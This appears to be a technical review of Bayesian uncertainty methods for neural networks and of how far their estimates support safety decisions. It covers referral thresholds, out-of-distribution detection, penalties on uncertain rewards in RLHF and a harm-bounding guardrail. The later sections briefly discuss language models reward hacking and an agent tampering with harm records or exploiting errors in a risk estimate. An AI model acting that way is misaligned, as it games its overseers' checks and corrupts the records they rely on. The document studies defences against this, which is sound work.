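| Coverage is too high although the mean is accurate | The noise or predictive variance is too large | Estimate the noise separately |
| Coverage is right on average but wrong in subgroups | The variance is large in the wrong places | Calculate coverage by predicted variance |
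| Sampler checks pass but shifted inputs give poor predictions | The prior or the model | Change the prior and resample |
| Scores change greatly with a new training set | Too few data, or an unstable noise estimate | Repeat the fit; try β-NLL if the network learns its noise |

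## What makes the estimates more stable, and at what cost?

Some of these failures have easy fixes, such as a smaller step size or the linearised predictive. When those are not enough, a user can sample the weights from a different distribution. This usually makes the variance more stable, but it requires an extra assumption that introduces its own errors.

### Changing the temperature

The simplest change is to lower the posterior's temperature. Setting the temperature of a Laplace Gaussian to T multiplies its covariance by T. In the two-weight network, the sampled variance at (1, 1) is then about 50T² + 0.01T, so lowering T from 1 to 0.014 reduces the variance from 50 to the correct 0.01. The mean also improves, from −4 to 0.93.

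But nearly all of that 0.01 still comes from the flat direction. The direction the data determine contributes only 0.00014, about a seventieth of what it should. With a million observations instead of a hundred, the correct variance would be one millionth, but the cooled Gaussian would still give about 0.01. Cooling also shrinks variance that should be large. In the one-weight network with an extra hidden unit, the same T would cut the linearised variance at x = 3 from 10.09 to 0.14.

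### Keeping only the directions that the data determine

In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) remove the flat directions first and then adjust the temperature of the rest. The method has four steps.

1. Find the d directions in which the GGN of a trained network has the largest curvature.
2. Choose the prior variance by maximising the evidence within those directions. (Doing this over all the weights gave an excessively large prior variance.)
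3. Draw weights that vary only along those directions, and run the original network with them.
4. Start with d = 1 and increase it until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a held-out calibration set.

They compare two scalings for step 3. In a direction with curvature λ, the standard posterior has variance 1/(λ + α). Mean-loss scaling divides the loss by the number of observations N, as most training code does, which changes the variance to 1/(λ/N + α). This raises the likelihood to the power 1/N, so all N observations together count as much as one. That warms the posterior, whereas cooling it helped in the cold-posterior experiments.

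Edeling and Coveney tested both scalings on a sum of two sine waves with noise of standard deviation 0.1, using a network of 2,701 weights. They also predicted concrete strength with a network of about a million weights. The target coverage was 90% for the sampled predictive and 95% for the linearised one. The table gives the number of directions that reached the target or, if 50 directions fell short, the coverage they achieved.

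| Task | Training points | Predictive | Mean-loss scaling | Standard scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 50 | Sampled | 2 directions | 31 directions |
| Sine waves | 1,000 | Sampled | 2 directions | 43 directions |
| Sine waves | 100 | Linearised | not shown | about 75% coverage |
| Sine waves | 1,000 | Linearised | not shown | about 40% coverage |
| Concrete | 927 | Sampled | 3 directions | about 60% coverage |
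| Concrete | 927 | Linearised | 4 directions | below the target |

Edeling and Coveney attribute the difference to how the variances shrink. Under the standard scaling, the variance in the leading directions falls as 1/N, so the method has to add weakly curved directions to reach the target. Samples along those directions leave the region where the Laplace approximation holds. With 1,000 points, these samples visibly worsened the mean prediction.

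Another reason for the low coverage is that the intervals include only uncertainty about the weights, whereas the calibration outcomes also contain noise. In the one-weight network, a 90% interval that came from the exact posterior but left out noise would contain only 13% of new observations. With d directions, the linearised variance averaged over the training inputs is at most σ²d/N. For d = 50, this bound is half the noise variance with 100 points and a twentieth of it with 1,000. Even with a perfect mean, such intervals would cover about 84% and 35% of outcomes, not far from the reported 75% and 40%. A correct posterior would therefore also have failed this test. The sampled intervals with 43 directions reached 90% only because the network's non-linearity widened them.

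Under mean-loss scaling, the same limit is σ²d, so one or two directions are enough to make the uncertainty about the weights as large as the noise. In the one-weight network, the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.91, and the 90% interval contains 88% of new observations. Adding the noise variance to the standard interval would give 90% coverage without changing the posterior.

### How much of this is still Bayesian?

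The mean-loss variance of 0.91 would be the same after a million observations, so it doesn't measure how much the model could learn from more data. It also depends on how the data are divided into batches, whereas Bayes' rule would give the same variance for any division. Using all 100 observations at once gives 0.91. Using two batches of 50, with the first result as the prior for the second, gives 0.48, and using one observation at a time gives the ordinary posterior variance of 0.01.

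Edeling and Coveney treat the two scalings as defining different posteriors and do not call the standard one defective. They work within a framework by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker that lets a loss replace the likelihood. The Gaussian still combines a prior with evidence from the data, but coverage determines how many directions it has and the choice of scaling largely determines its width, so the result is best read as a calibrated interval. The reported coverage is slightly optimistic because it was measured on the same data used to choose d. With about 103 calibration points for the concrete dataset, the standard error of the coverage is three percentage points.

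In a third experiment, the extra variance worsened the output of a network with 1.6 million weights that generated molecules as strings of characters. With the weights fixed at their trained values, 8,692 of 10,000 strings passed basic chemical checks. Mean-loss scaling reduced this to 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three, while the standard scaling left it almost unchanged. With three directions, the network also produced more very long molecules. Small steps change the output most in the directions that the data determine, so extra variance there can damage a network just as flat directions can.

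### Following the curve

The samples can instead follow the curved surface of weights that fit the data. Roy and colleagues' Laplace diffusion, which reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST without linearising, draws each sample as follows.

1. Start at the MAP estimate.
2. Compute the k largest curvatures of the GGN at the current weights, Λ, and their directions, U.
3. Draw k standard Gaussian numbers ε and move the weights by √h·U(Λ + αI)^(−1/2)ε, where h is the step size.
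4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the step sizes add up to 1, and keep the final weights.

A single step with h = 1 would give the ordinary Laplace Gaussian without its flat part. Smaller steps let the directions change as the weights move. In the two-weight network, a path from (1, 1) raises or lowers both weights together, giving the slope a variance of about 0.01. A path from (10, 0.1) mostly changes the small weight and gives the slope about the same variance. The method therefore removes both the excess variance and the dependence on weight scale, at least near the data.

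The table shows the larger of the two sets of results that Roy and colleagues report. The first three columns are negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better. The last column measures how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
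| Sampled Laplace | 3.669 | 4.507 | 0.997 | 71.7% | 0.599 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.295 | 0.423 | 0.614 | 86.3% | 0.854 |
| Laplace diffusion | 0.040 | 0.275 | 0.403 | 88.9% | 0.862 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.047 | 0.280 | 0.343 | 89.9% | 0.868 |
| SWAG | 0.032 | 0.259 | 0.393 | 88.4% | 0.876 |
| MAP estimate | 0.042 | 0.279 | 0.333 | 91.3% | 0.878 |

The diffusion clearly repairs sampled Laplace. Its advantage over linearised Laplace is harder to judge, because Roy and colleagues tuned the prior precision for the sampled predictive and used the same value for all three methods. Compared with the plain MAP network, the diffusion gained almost nothing on the two easier datasets. On CIFAR-10 it did worse by every measure in the table. Its score in the other set of results was better, at 0.345, but still worse than the MAP network's 0.333.

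One likely reason is that the diffusion never moves along flat directions. In the one-weight network with an extra hidden unit, it would leave the unit's outgoing weight at zero and give a variance of 0.09 at x = 3 instead of 10.09. Roy and colleagues describe a second diffusion that moves only along the surface where the training predictions stay the same. They prove that it gives zero variance at the training inputs and a positive variance at any new input whose prediction changes somewhere on that surface. They combined the two diffusions in a small regression problem but used only the first on the image benchmarks.

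Each sample needs a new curvature calculation at every step, so the computation grows quickly. On MNIST, 20 samples with a step size of 0.05 require 400 curvature calculations, while linearised Laplace requires one. For CIFAR-10, each calculation used 5,000 iterations. Storing 5,000 directions for a ResNet-18 would take about 220 gigabytes. Diagonal or block versions of the GGN would need less computation, but they would break the invariance that motivates the method.

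In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) follow the low-loss surface without computing curvature. They start several copies of the trained network and give each one a random direction. They repeatedly move each copy a small step in its direction, then run a few steps of gradient descent to bring it back to low loss. A second network then learns a coordinate system in which these paths are straight, so they can draw a new sample by picking a point along a path.

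The method's negative log-likelihood was lower than a deep ensemble's on MNIST (0.12 against 0.17) but higher on Fashion-MNIST (0.58 against 0.47). On six small tabular datasets, it was lower on two, higher on three and equal on one. The method's largest advantage was on CIFAR-10 (0.70 against 1.55), where only the last two layers of a ResNet-18 were treated as uncertain. But that ensemble was a weak baseline, since Sommer and colleagues report about 0.30 for an ensemble with the same architecture.

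Reichlin and colleagues spread their samples evenly along each path, so the variance depends on how far the paths go. In their small regression task, each path had 100 steps of length 0.1. Using 200 steps instead could widen the distribution considerably, even if the data and prior stayed the same. The method can produce useful diversity, but it doesn't ensure that the amount of diversity matches the posterior.

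### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

If the user fixes all the earlier layers, the network's output is linear in the last layer's weights. The sampled and linearised predictive distributions then agree, and the low-loss weights no longer lie on a curved surface that samples from the Gaussian can leave. For regression with Gaussian noise, the Laplace approximation gives the exact posterior over the last layer's weights.

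The covariance matrix is also much smaller. A last layer that turns 512 features into ten class scores has 5,130 weights, so its matrix has 26 million entries, compared with 125 trillion for a whole ResNet-18. Even so, Roy and colleagues found the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network too large for an exact calculation and used only the last 1,000 parameters.

Last-layer Laplace avoided the collapse of the sampled predictive distribution in all the reported experiments, but its scores were close to, and slightly worse than, the MAP network's on all three datasets. It may be stable partly because it has little effect on the predictions.

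The method treats the features as known, so if two inputs produce the same features, it gives them the same variance, however different they are. To see the effect, add a second input d to the two-weight network:

f(x, d) = w₂·(w₁x + v·d)

Suppose d was zero in all 100 observations. Weight decay then sets v = 0, so the last layer receives the same feature for every value of d. At x = 1 and d = 1, last-layer Laplace gives a variance of 0.01, the same as at d = 0. The full linearised predictive gives 10.01 because it includes the uncertainty about v. The true posterior variance is about 41.

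This is an extreme case of the general rule that fixing weights cannot raise the linearised variance. The estimate omits uncertainty about how the network would respond to a feature that did not vary in the training data. Last-layer methods can still give higher uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, but only if the earlier layers map those inputs to unusual features.

### Starting short chains from trained networks

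A Bayesian deep ensemble starts a short chain from each trained network in a deep ensemble and pools the draws. It therefore samples from several regions of weight space, whereas a single chain explores one region in detail but may never reach another. An ordinary deep ensemble also covers several regions, but it takes only one point from each.

Sommer and colleagues use this design for the sampler in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, called MILE. It has four stages.

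1. Train K networks from different random starts.
2. Start a microcanonical chain at each one, using the training learning rate as the initial step size.
3. Run 50,000 warm-up steps, most of which tune the step size until the energy error is small.
4. Run 10,000 sampling steps, keep a subset of the draws and give every chain equal weight.

Starting the chains from trained networks keeps them out of regions with very low probability, where they might otherwise get stuck. The warm-up is still necessary, because the point of highest density is not typical of the posterior. In the one-weight network, for example, keeping only draws very near the trained weight would give an estimated variance of almost zero.

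Each step uses two gradients, so a chain takes a predictable 120,000 gradient evaluations on the full dataset. With the same number of evaluations, NUTS would draw fewer than 120 samples if each one reached the usual cap of 1,024, even without a warm-up. Sommer and colleagues report up to tenfold speedups over NUTS-based methods, with equal or better predictions. Part of the saving comes from omitting the accept-or-reject step.

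For large datasets, Sommer and colleagues developed pSMILE, the minibatch version with rescaled noise and an energy check. pSMILE increases the step size by 2% after an unusually small energy error and reduces it by 2% after an unusually large one.

On three small regression tasks, a simpler minibatch version without the energy check or automatic step size made as many passes through the data as MILE. Its average log predictive density, where higher is better, was 0.63 against MILE's 0.67 on aircraft-wing noise, 0.22 against 0.23 on bicycle hire, and 2.02 against 2.20 on building energy. The first two differences are within the variation between data splits, but on building energy the minibatch version fell short of MILE by about three times the larger of the two standard deviations.

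The image experiments compared pSMILE with a deep ensemble and two other minibatch samplers. One of those samplers, cSGLD, repeatedly raises the step size to leave a region, then lowers it to sample the next. The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 log density | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette log density | Imagenette accuracy |
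|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | −0.986 | 76.9% |
| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | −0.784 | 75.8% |
| cSGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | −0.782 | 76.4% |
| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | −0.771 | 77.3% |

Sommer and Rügamer argue for sampling partly by comparing pSMILE with the ensemble on CIFAR-10, where pSMILE raises the typical probability of the correct class from about 74% to 77%. They helped develop both MILE and pSMILE, so they are advocating their own samplers. A rival method, cSGLD, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, which supports their general case for sampling more than it supports pSMILE in particular.

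The comparison also favours the samplers, because their chains start from trained networks that already form a deep ensemble, and sampling always takes additional computation. A stricter test would use that additional computation to train more ensemble members. The earlier study of local posteriors, which did not test these samplers, found no advantage over large enough plain ensembles on familiar data.

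### Do short chains sample the posterior?

The pooled variance of a Bayesian deep ensemble is the average variance within the chains plus the variance between their means. A plain ensemble has only the variance between its members. In the one-weight network, where ordinary weight decay leaves an ensemble with no variance, short chains started from its members would add the missing 0.01 and give the correct posterior variance.

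They would also be correct in the two-weight network if they explored the arms of the hyperbola, because its two branches contain the same functions. MILE gives each chain equal weight, so if the regions contain different functions, each region counts in proportion to how often training ends there, not to its posterior probability.

Sommer and colleagues openly say that they rely on the trained ensemble to find the regions and spend little computation exploring each one. The method is therefore best described as an improved ensemble that adds local uncertainty. It approximates the posterior only if the regions give the same predictions or if training happens to find them in proportion to their posterior probability. Better test scores do not show that either condition holds.

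### Comparison with a plain deep ensemble

A plain ensemble's variance estimate is also unstable: with five networks, its relative standard error is 71% if their predictions are roughly Gaussian. Adding thousands of draws around the same five networks reduces the error in the variance within regions, but the variance between regions is still estimated from only five starting points.

An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can also be stable but wrong. Reichlin and colleagues observed that very small networks in an ensemble tend to converge to the same solution, which leaves little variance between them. Retraining the ensemble would then give the same low variance each time.

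The table compares the repairs with this baseline. "Added computation" means computation beyond training one network.

| Method | Stability | Added computation | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep ensemble | Noisy variance with few members | Training the other members | Too little variance where training leads all members to the same answer |
| Cooled Laplace | Prevents the collapse, but the variance depends on the chosen temperature | Little beyond the Laplace approximation | Also shrinks variance that should be large |
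| A few directions with mean-loss scaling | Needed 2 directions with both 50 and 1,000 points on the sine waves | A few curvature directions and a calibration set | Does not shrink with more data; no variance in flat directions |
| Laplace diffusion | Prevents the collapse and the dependence on weight scale near the data | New curvatures at every step of every sample | No variance in flat directions |
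| Walking along the low-loss surface | Depends on the length of the paths | Many short training runs and a second network | The width does not follow from Bayes' rule |
| Last-layer Laplace | Sampled and linearised predictives agree | One small matrix | Ignores uncertainty about the features |
| MILE | Automatic tuning and a fixed budget | Training the other members, then 120,000 full gradients per chain | Equal weight for every chain; a small step-size error |
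| pSMILE | Improved a small language model at every initial step size tested | Training the other members, then minibatch chains | The same as MILE, plus error from minibatch noise |

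## What can these estimates support in safety decisions?

Suppose a system acts on a network's prediction unless the predictive standard deviation exceeds 0.5, in which case it calls a human. The two-weight network computes the same line at the balanced weights (1, 1) and the rescaled weights (10, 0.1). At x = 1, however, the sampled Laplace standard deviation is about 7.1 at the balanced weights and about 0.18 at the rescaled ones, so the system calls a human only at the balanced weights. The linearised predictive gives the correct value of 0.1 at both.

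All these standard deviations grow in proportion to |x|, so the rule lets the system act alone only when x is close enough to zero. The limit is |x| = 5 under the true posterior, but sampling gives about 2.8 for the rescaled weights and 0.07 for the balanced ones.

The threshold for calling a human should reflect the losses from prediction errors and from reviews. Suppose the loss from a prediction is its squared error, and a human review finds the noise-free answer but adds a loss of c. Acting on the posterior mean adds an expected loss of V(x) to the unavoidable loss from noise, so calling the human is worthwhile when V(x) > c. A threshold of 0.5 on the standard deviation corresponds to c = 0.25. At the balanced weights, the system therefore incurs a loss of 0.25 for a review that prevents an expected loss of 0.01.

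### What each error costs

If the variance is inflated everywhere, the system sends every case to reviewers without usefully indicating which ones deserve attention. Reviewers may then raise the threshold until the workload is manageable. But if the variance depends on where training stopped, a threshold tuned on one network may be unsafe for the next. At the balanced weights, a threshold of 10 would let the system act alone up to |x| = 1.4. If the next training run stops at the rescaled weights, the same threshold would let it act alone up to |x| = 57, where the true standard deviation is 5.7.

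A correction that shrinks the variance can hide a real risk. In the one-weight network with the extra hidden unit, the linearised standard deviation at x = 3 is 3.2, so the system calls a human. Cooling to T = 0.014, the temperature that corrected the sampled variance of the two-weight network, lowers the standard deviation to 0.38, and treating the unit's outgoing weight as known lowers it to 0.3. With either change, the system acts alone on an input where the data do not determine the prediction. This error may go unnoticed until a wrong prediction does damage, whereas reviewers will notice an inflated variance because it adds to their workload.

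### Ranking tolerates a wrong scale

The system could instead refer the 5% of inputs with the largest variance. In the two-weight network, this rule picks the same inputs whichever of the three variances the user computes, because all three are proportional to x² and so put the inputs in the same order.

Errors that differ between inputs can change which input has the larger variance. With the extra hidden unit, the linearised variance is 10.09 at x = 3 and 0.16 at x = −4. Treating the unit's outgoing weight as known reduces the variance at x = 3 to 0.09, so x = −4 then has the larger variance.

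Referring a fixed share also means referring 5% of inputs each day, whether all of them are familiar or none are. A system that should refer more inputs when they are unfamiliar needs an uncertainty threshold, which requires estimates with the right scale.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection, or spotting inputs unlike the training data, is a ranking task. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Izmailov and colleagues measured AUROC for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with images from two other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. For HMC, they ranked inputs by the averaged confidence in the predicted class, not by the predictive variance.

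| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and Mahalanobis are specialised detectors that need no posterior. ODIN slightly adjusts the input and rescales the network's outputs, while the Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. HMC did slightly better than the ensemble on both datasets, but on house numbers it did much worse than both specialised detectors.

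The practical gap between HMC and Mahalanobis is larger than the difference in their scores. If the uncertainty scores were Gaussian with equal spread for familiar and unfamiliar images, a threshold set to refer 5% of familiar photographs would also refer about 51% of the house numbers with HMC and 96% with Mahalanobis.

Better sampling would not necessarily close this gap, because predictive variance does not measure unfamiliarity. In the one-weight network, all the data are at x = 1, so x = 0.1 is unfamiliar. The variance there is correctly a hundredth of the variance at x = 1, because every plausible line passes close to zero at x = 0.1. An unfamiliar image will also get a low variance if all plausible networks make the same prediction for it. Detecting unfamiliar images does not guarantee accuracy on corrupted ones either, since HMC did the first reasonably well and the second badly.

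The HMC scores date from 2021, and newer work has mostly improved approximations that need less computation. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and fit independent Gaussians to the entries of the thin matrices. Weights that share an entry are therefore correlated. The method detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than independent Gaussians on the weights themselves, with up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks. Ensembles could still have better likelihoods on familiar data. The factorisation also restricts which functions the network can represent, so better detection does not show that the approximation is closer to the original posterior.

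### Language models

For language models, researchers usually sample or approximate only a small part of the weights. Sommer and Rügamer cite a 2025 experiment by Duffield and colleagues, who ran stochastic-gradient HMC on 218 million of the 8 billion weights of Llama 3. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training, but the loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40. If this is the usual average negative log-likelihood, the model gave each correct token about 18% less probability on average. A developer could avoid this increase in loss by using the samples only to flag unfamiliar inputs and generating text with the original model.

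This is good evidence that sampling can help rank inputs, but we can learn little from it about the scale of the uncertainty, which AUROC does not measure.

The Laplace approximation usually enters through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trained product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + s·BA

where s is a constant. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains A and B and then fits a Gaussian to them.

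The two-weight network is the smallest example of such a product, so larger products have the same problems. If A and B have rank r, replacing B by BM and A by M⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix M. This gives r² flat directions for every adapted matrix (64 at r = 8, a common choice), however much data there is. Sampling A and B from the Gaussian can therefore inflate the variance, by an amount that depends on the prior precision and the scale of the trained matrices. Linearising helps for the same reason as before.

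Standard tests of these methods may not reveal such problems. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning hardly changes accuracy on several of the usual datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On these datasets, Bayesian fine-tuning does little more than recalibrate a model that could already answer the questions.

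Recalibration may still be worth having. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but worsened the negative log-likelihood from 1.66 to 2.61, a sign of severe overconfidence. Temperature scaling is a much simpler way to recalibrate. It adjusts all the model's probabilities with a single number chosen on validation data. On another science quiz, Samplawski and colleagues found it competitive with two recent Bayesian methods across a range of model sizes. Temperature scaling can't identify which questions are unfamiliar because it uses the same number for all of them, so good calibration on familiar questions is no evidence that a method has found the posterior.

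One of the two Bayesian methods, TFB, adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter. It looks for the most noise that keeps performance on a chosen dataset within a set tolerance. The user's choice of tolerance therefore determines the variance to which the 0.5 rule is applied.

Other recent work is limited as evidence in the same way. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cuts calibration error by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, using an approximation based on Gaussian processes instead of Laplace or HMC. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes Laplace-style curvature at a fixed checkpoint, without fine-tuning an adapter. This takes less work, but the checkpoint may not be a mode of the posterior, so the scale of the variance needs a separate check.

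### Reconstructing a heart

The Laplace approximation, HMC and NUTS all worked in one medical example. Verhülsdonk, Grandits and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the two lower chambers of a heart from a sparse set of measured points in *Uncertainty Quantification for Cardiac Shape Reconstruction with Deep Signed Distance Functions*. They first train a network on 40 heart shapes. The network takes a point in space and a code of 64 numbers that describes one heart, and returns the distance from the point to each surface. For a new patient, they keep the network's weights fixed and infer only the code.

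They compared Laplace Gaussians centred on 20 MAP estimates with 20 chains each of HMC and NUTS. For each point on the reconstructed surface, they checked whether the true distance fell inside the predicted interval. All three methods had good coverage on average.

This problem has only 64 unknowns, so it is much easier than sampling a network's weights. However, fixing the weights leaves out uncertainty about the network. If a patient's heart has a feature that none of the 40 training hearts had, the network may be unable to reproduce it with any code, and the intervals may not widen to reflect this.

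Choices about scale also affect the coverage. The likelihood uses mean-loss scaling, as the active-subspace method did, so all the measured points together count as one observation. The researchers set the noise variance to 1 for the comparison, and later got better calibration by inferring it along with the code. The good coverage therefore supports the whole model with its chosen scale, but does not by itself show that the samplers would give the right variance under a standard likelihood.

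Verhülsdonk and colleagues recommend the Laplace approximation when time is short, but their timings suggest that it saves little time. The Laplace approximation took 164 seconds, mostly to find the MAP estimate, while a single NUTS chain took 57 seconds for 100 draws and 191 seconds for 500. The shorter chain had an effective sample size of 63, which would leave a random error of about 18% in an estimated variance. The longer one had 303, for an error of about 8%. A clinician who needs only a map of the uncertain regions could accept either error. Someone planning an incision with a safety margin would also need to know that the intervals are accurate at that spot, which coverage averaged over the surface cannot show.

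### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. The language model may learn to produce responses that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. These responses often differ from any that people have compared, so an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty might reveal them.

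*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies Laplace-LoRA to a trained reward model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a similar penalty to choose the best of N responses. It scores each response as r − λu, where r is the predicted reward, u is its uncertainty and λ is a number the user chooses.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. They imagine an adversary who replaces the posterior p over the reward with a more pessimistic distribution Q. The adversary pays β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from p. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

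−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

which equals μ − σ²/(2β) if p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². By default they set β to the strength of the penalty that already keeps the language model close to its starting point, so the user has nothing left to tune.

This score combines the reward and the variance in one number, so it needs the right scale even though it looks like a ranking. Suppose β = 1 and the language model can give three responses.

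| Response | Mean reward | Correct variance | Score | Score if variances are 10 times too large | Score if variances are 10 times too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull but safe | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | **0** | 0.99 |
| Good | 2 | 1 | **1.5** | −3 | 1.95 |
| Exploits the reward model | 3 | 6 | 0 | −27 | **2.7** |

With the correct variances, the good response has the highest score. Inflated variances favour the dull response, and variances that are too small favour the exploit. Tuning λ on held-out data can correct for a constant-factor error in the variances. Hahami and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why tuned penalties work, and call calibration essential when the penalty comes from theory.

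The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 1 and the other two give it 0. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16, but the Gaussian version gives −0.09, lower than any of the ten rewards. For the sampled Laplace predictive of the two-weight network, the exact formula gives minus infinity for every β up to 10, because the samples have such a long tail towards low values.

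Random errors are more dangerous here than in a referral system, because training searches for responses with high scores. With an ensemble of five models whose predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance for only 1.8% of responses. But among 100 responses with independent errors, there is an 83% chance that at least one has such an underestimate. If that response also has a high mean reward, the system is likely to choose it.

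*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Bayesian methods for reward models. One of its measures is the share of comparisons that a model gets wrong even though the intervals for the two rewards do not overlap. This measure is useful because an uncertainty penalty does not prevent such confident errors. Model size and initial weights affected performance most. The paper evaluates the uncertainty estimates themselves, so it does not show how reliable they remain after a language model has trained against them.

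The same uncertainty can also guide which comparisons people judge next. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this with a last-layer Laplace approximation fitted to about 512 weights of a reward model. The estimates can be much less accurate for this use, because a badly chosen comparison wastes some labelling effort but does not by itself release a harmful response.

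### Bounding the probability of harm

The most demanding proposal is to block any action whose probability of harm might exceed a limit. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories about the world, each of which gives every action a probability of harm. They use the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain plausible, rather than the posterior average, which is not cautious enough because the true theory might be one of the improbable ones.

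A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains plausible. While it does, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is at least the true probability. The proof requires the exact posterior and a true theory with non-zero prior probability, but not independent observations.

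Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of at least 1% and the user wants a 95% guarantee. Then α must be below 0.0005, say 0.0004. After some observations, the posterior looks like this.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

Theory C is still plausible, so the bound is 60%, although the average probability of harm is only 1.2%. If an approximation gave C a posterior probability of 0.01% and moved the rest of C's probability to A, the average would barely change, at 1.1%, but C would drop out of the set and the bound would fall to 2%. Even 1,000 independent draws from the exact posterior would miss C 37% of the time. A Laplace approximation around A, or a chain that never leaves A, would always miss C.

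The bound therefore depends on the small posterior probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate and have almost no effect on ordinary test scores. A posterior that is too wide keeps theories that predict harm plausible for too long, which blocks safe actions.

The theorem is also hard to apply to a neural network, because it covers a countable set of theories, while a Gaussian prior gives every individual weight setting probability zero. Someone would have to sort the weight settings into countably many groups and justify a minimum prior probability for the group that contains the truth. If no setting of the network describes the world correctly, there is no such group.

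Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. There were only 1,024 possible reward rules, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of harm. So even exact inference leaves a choice between blocking too much and blocking too little.

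Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed frequent explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. If 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a risk below about 0.04% per action.

Perfect sampling would not fix errors in the record of harm either. One theory may describe when harm occurs and another when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the records as a harm, so that a cautious agent would avoid tampering even the first time. They list as open problems the amount of computation needed for posteriors and the effect of approximation errors, including the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

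### What an assessor should require

All of this evidence comes from research experiments. None of it shows a developer relying on posterior variance to decide whether a model is safe to release, so if a developer claims to do this, an assessor should ask for evidence specific to that use.

Direct testing can check only moderately small probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per action is below 1%, an assessor needs about 300 independent trials without harm, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The trials must also resemble the situations in which the system will act. A claim that the risk is one in a million therefore depends almost entirely on the model, the prior and the accuracy of the posterior.

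| Use | What has to be right | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Referring a fixed share of inputs | The order of the inputs | Error rates on the inputs the system keeps, including shifted ones; a comparison with a plain network's confidence |
| Referring above a fixed threshold | The variance at each input | The same referral decisions from several retrained networks; coverage at low and high predicted variance |
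| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | The order of familiar and unfamiliar inputs | The detection rate at the false-alarm rate in use, on kinds of input that nobody used for tuning; a comparison with detectors that need no posterior |
| Stating a fine-tuned language model's confidence | The probability of each answer | A comparison with temperature scaling, on unfamiliar questions as well as familiar ones |
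| Giving a medical interval | The width at each location | Coverage by location and patient group; results under other noise assumptions; an estimate of the uncertainty that fixed weights omit |
| Penalising uncertain rewards | The variance relative to the reward | Human ratings of the responses that the language model gives after training against the penalised reward |
| Choosing questions for human judges | Roughly, the order of the questions | Fewer labels for the same accuracy than with random questions |
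| Bounding the probability of harm | Small posterior probabilities, the prior and the record of harm | A limit on the approximation error that includes improbable theories; a justified minimum prior probability for the truth; the total risk over all actions |
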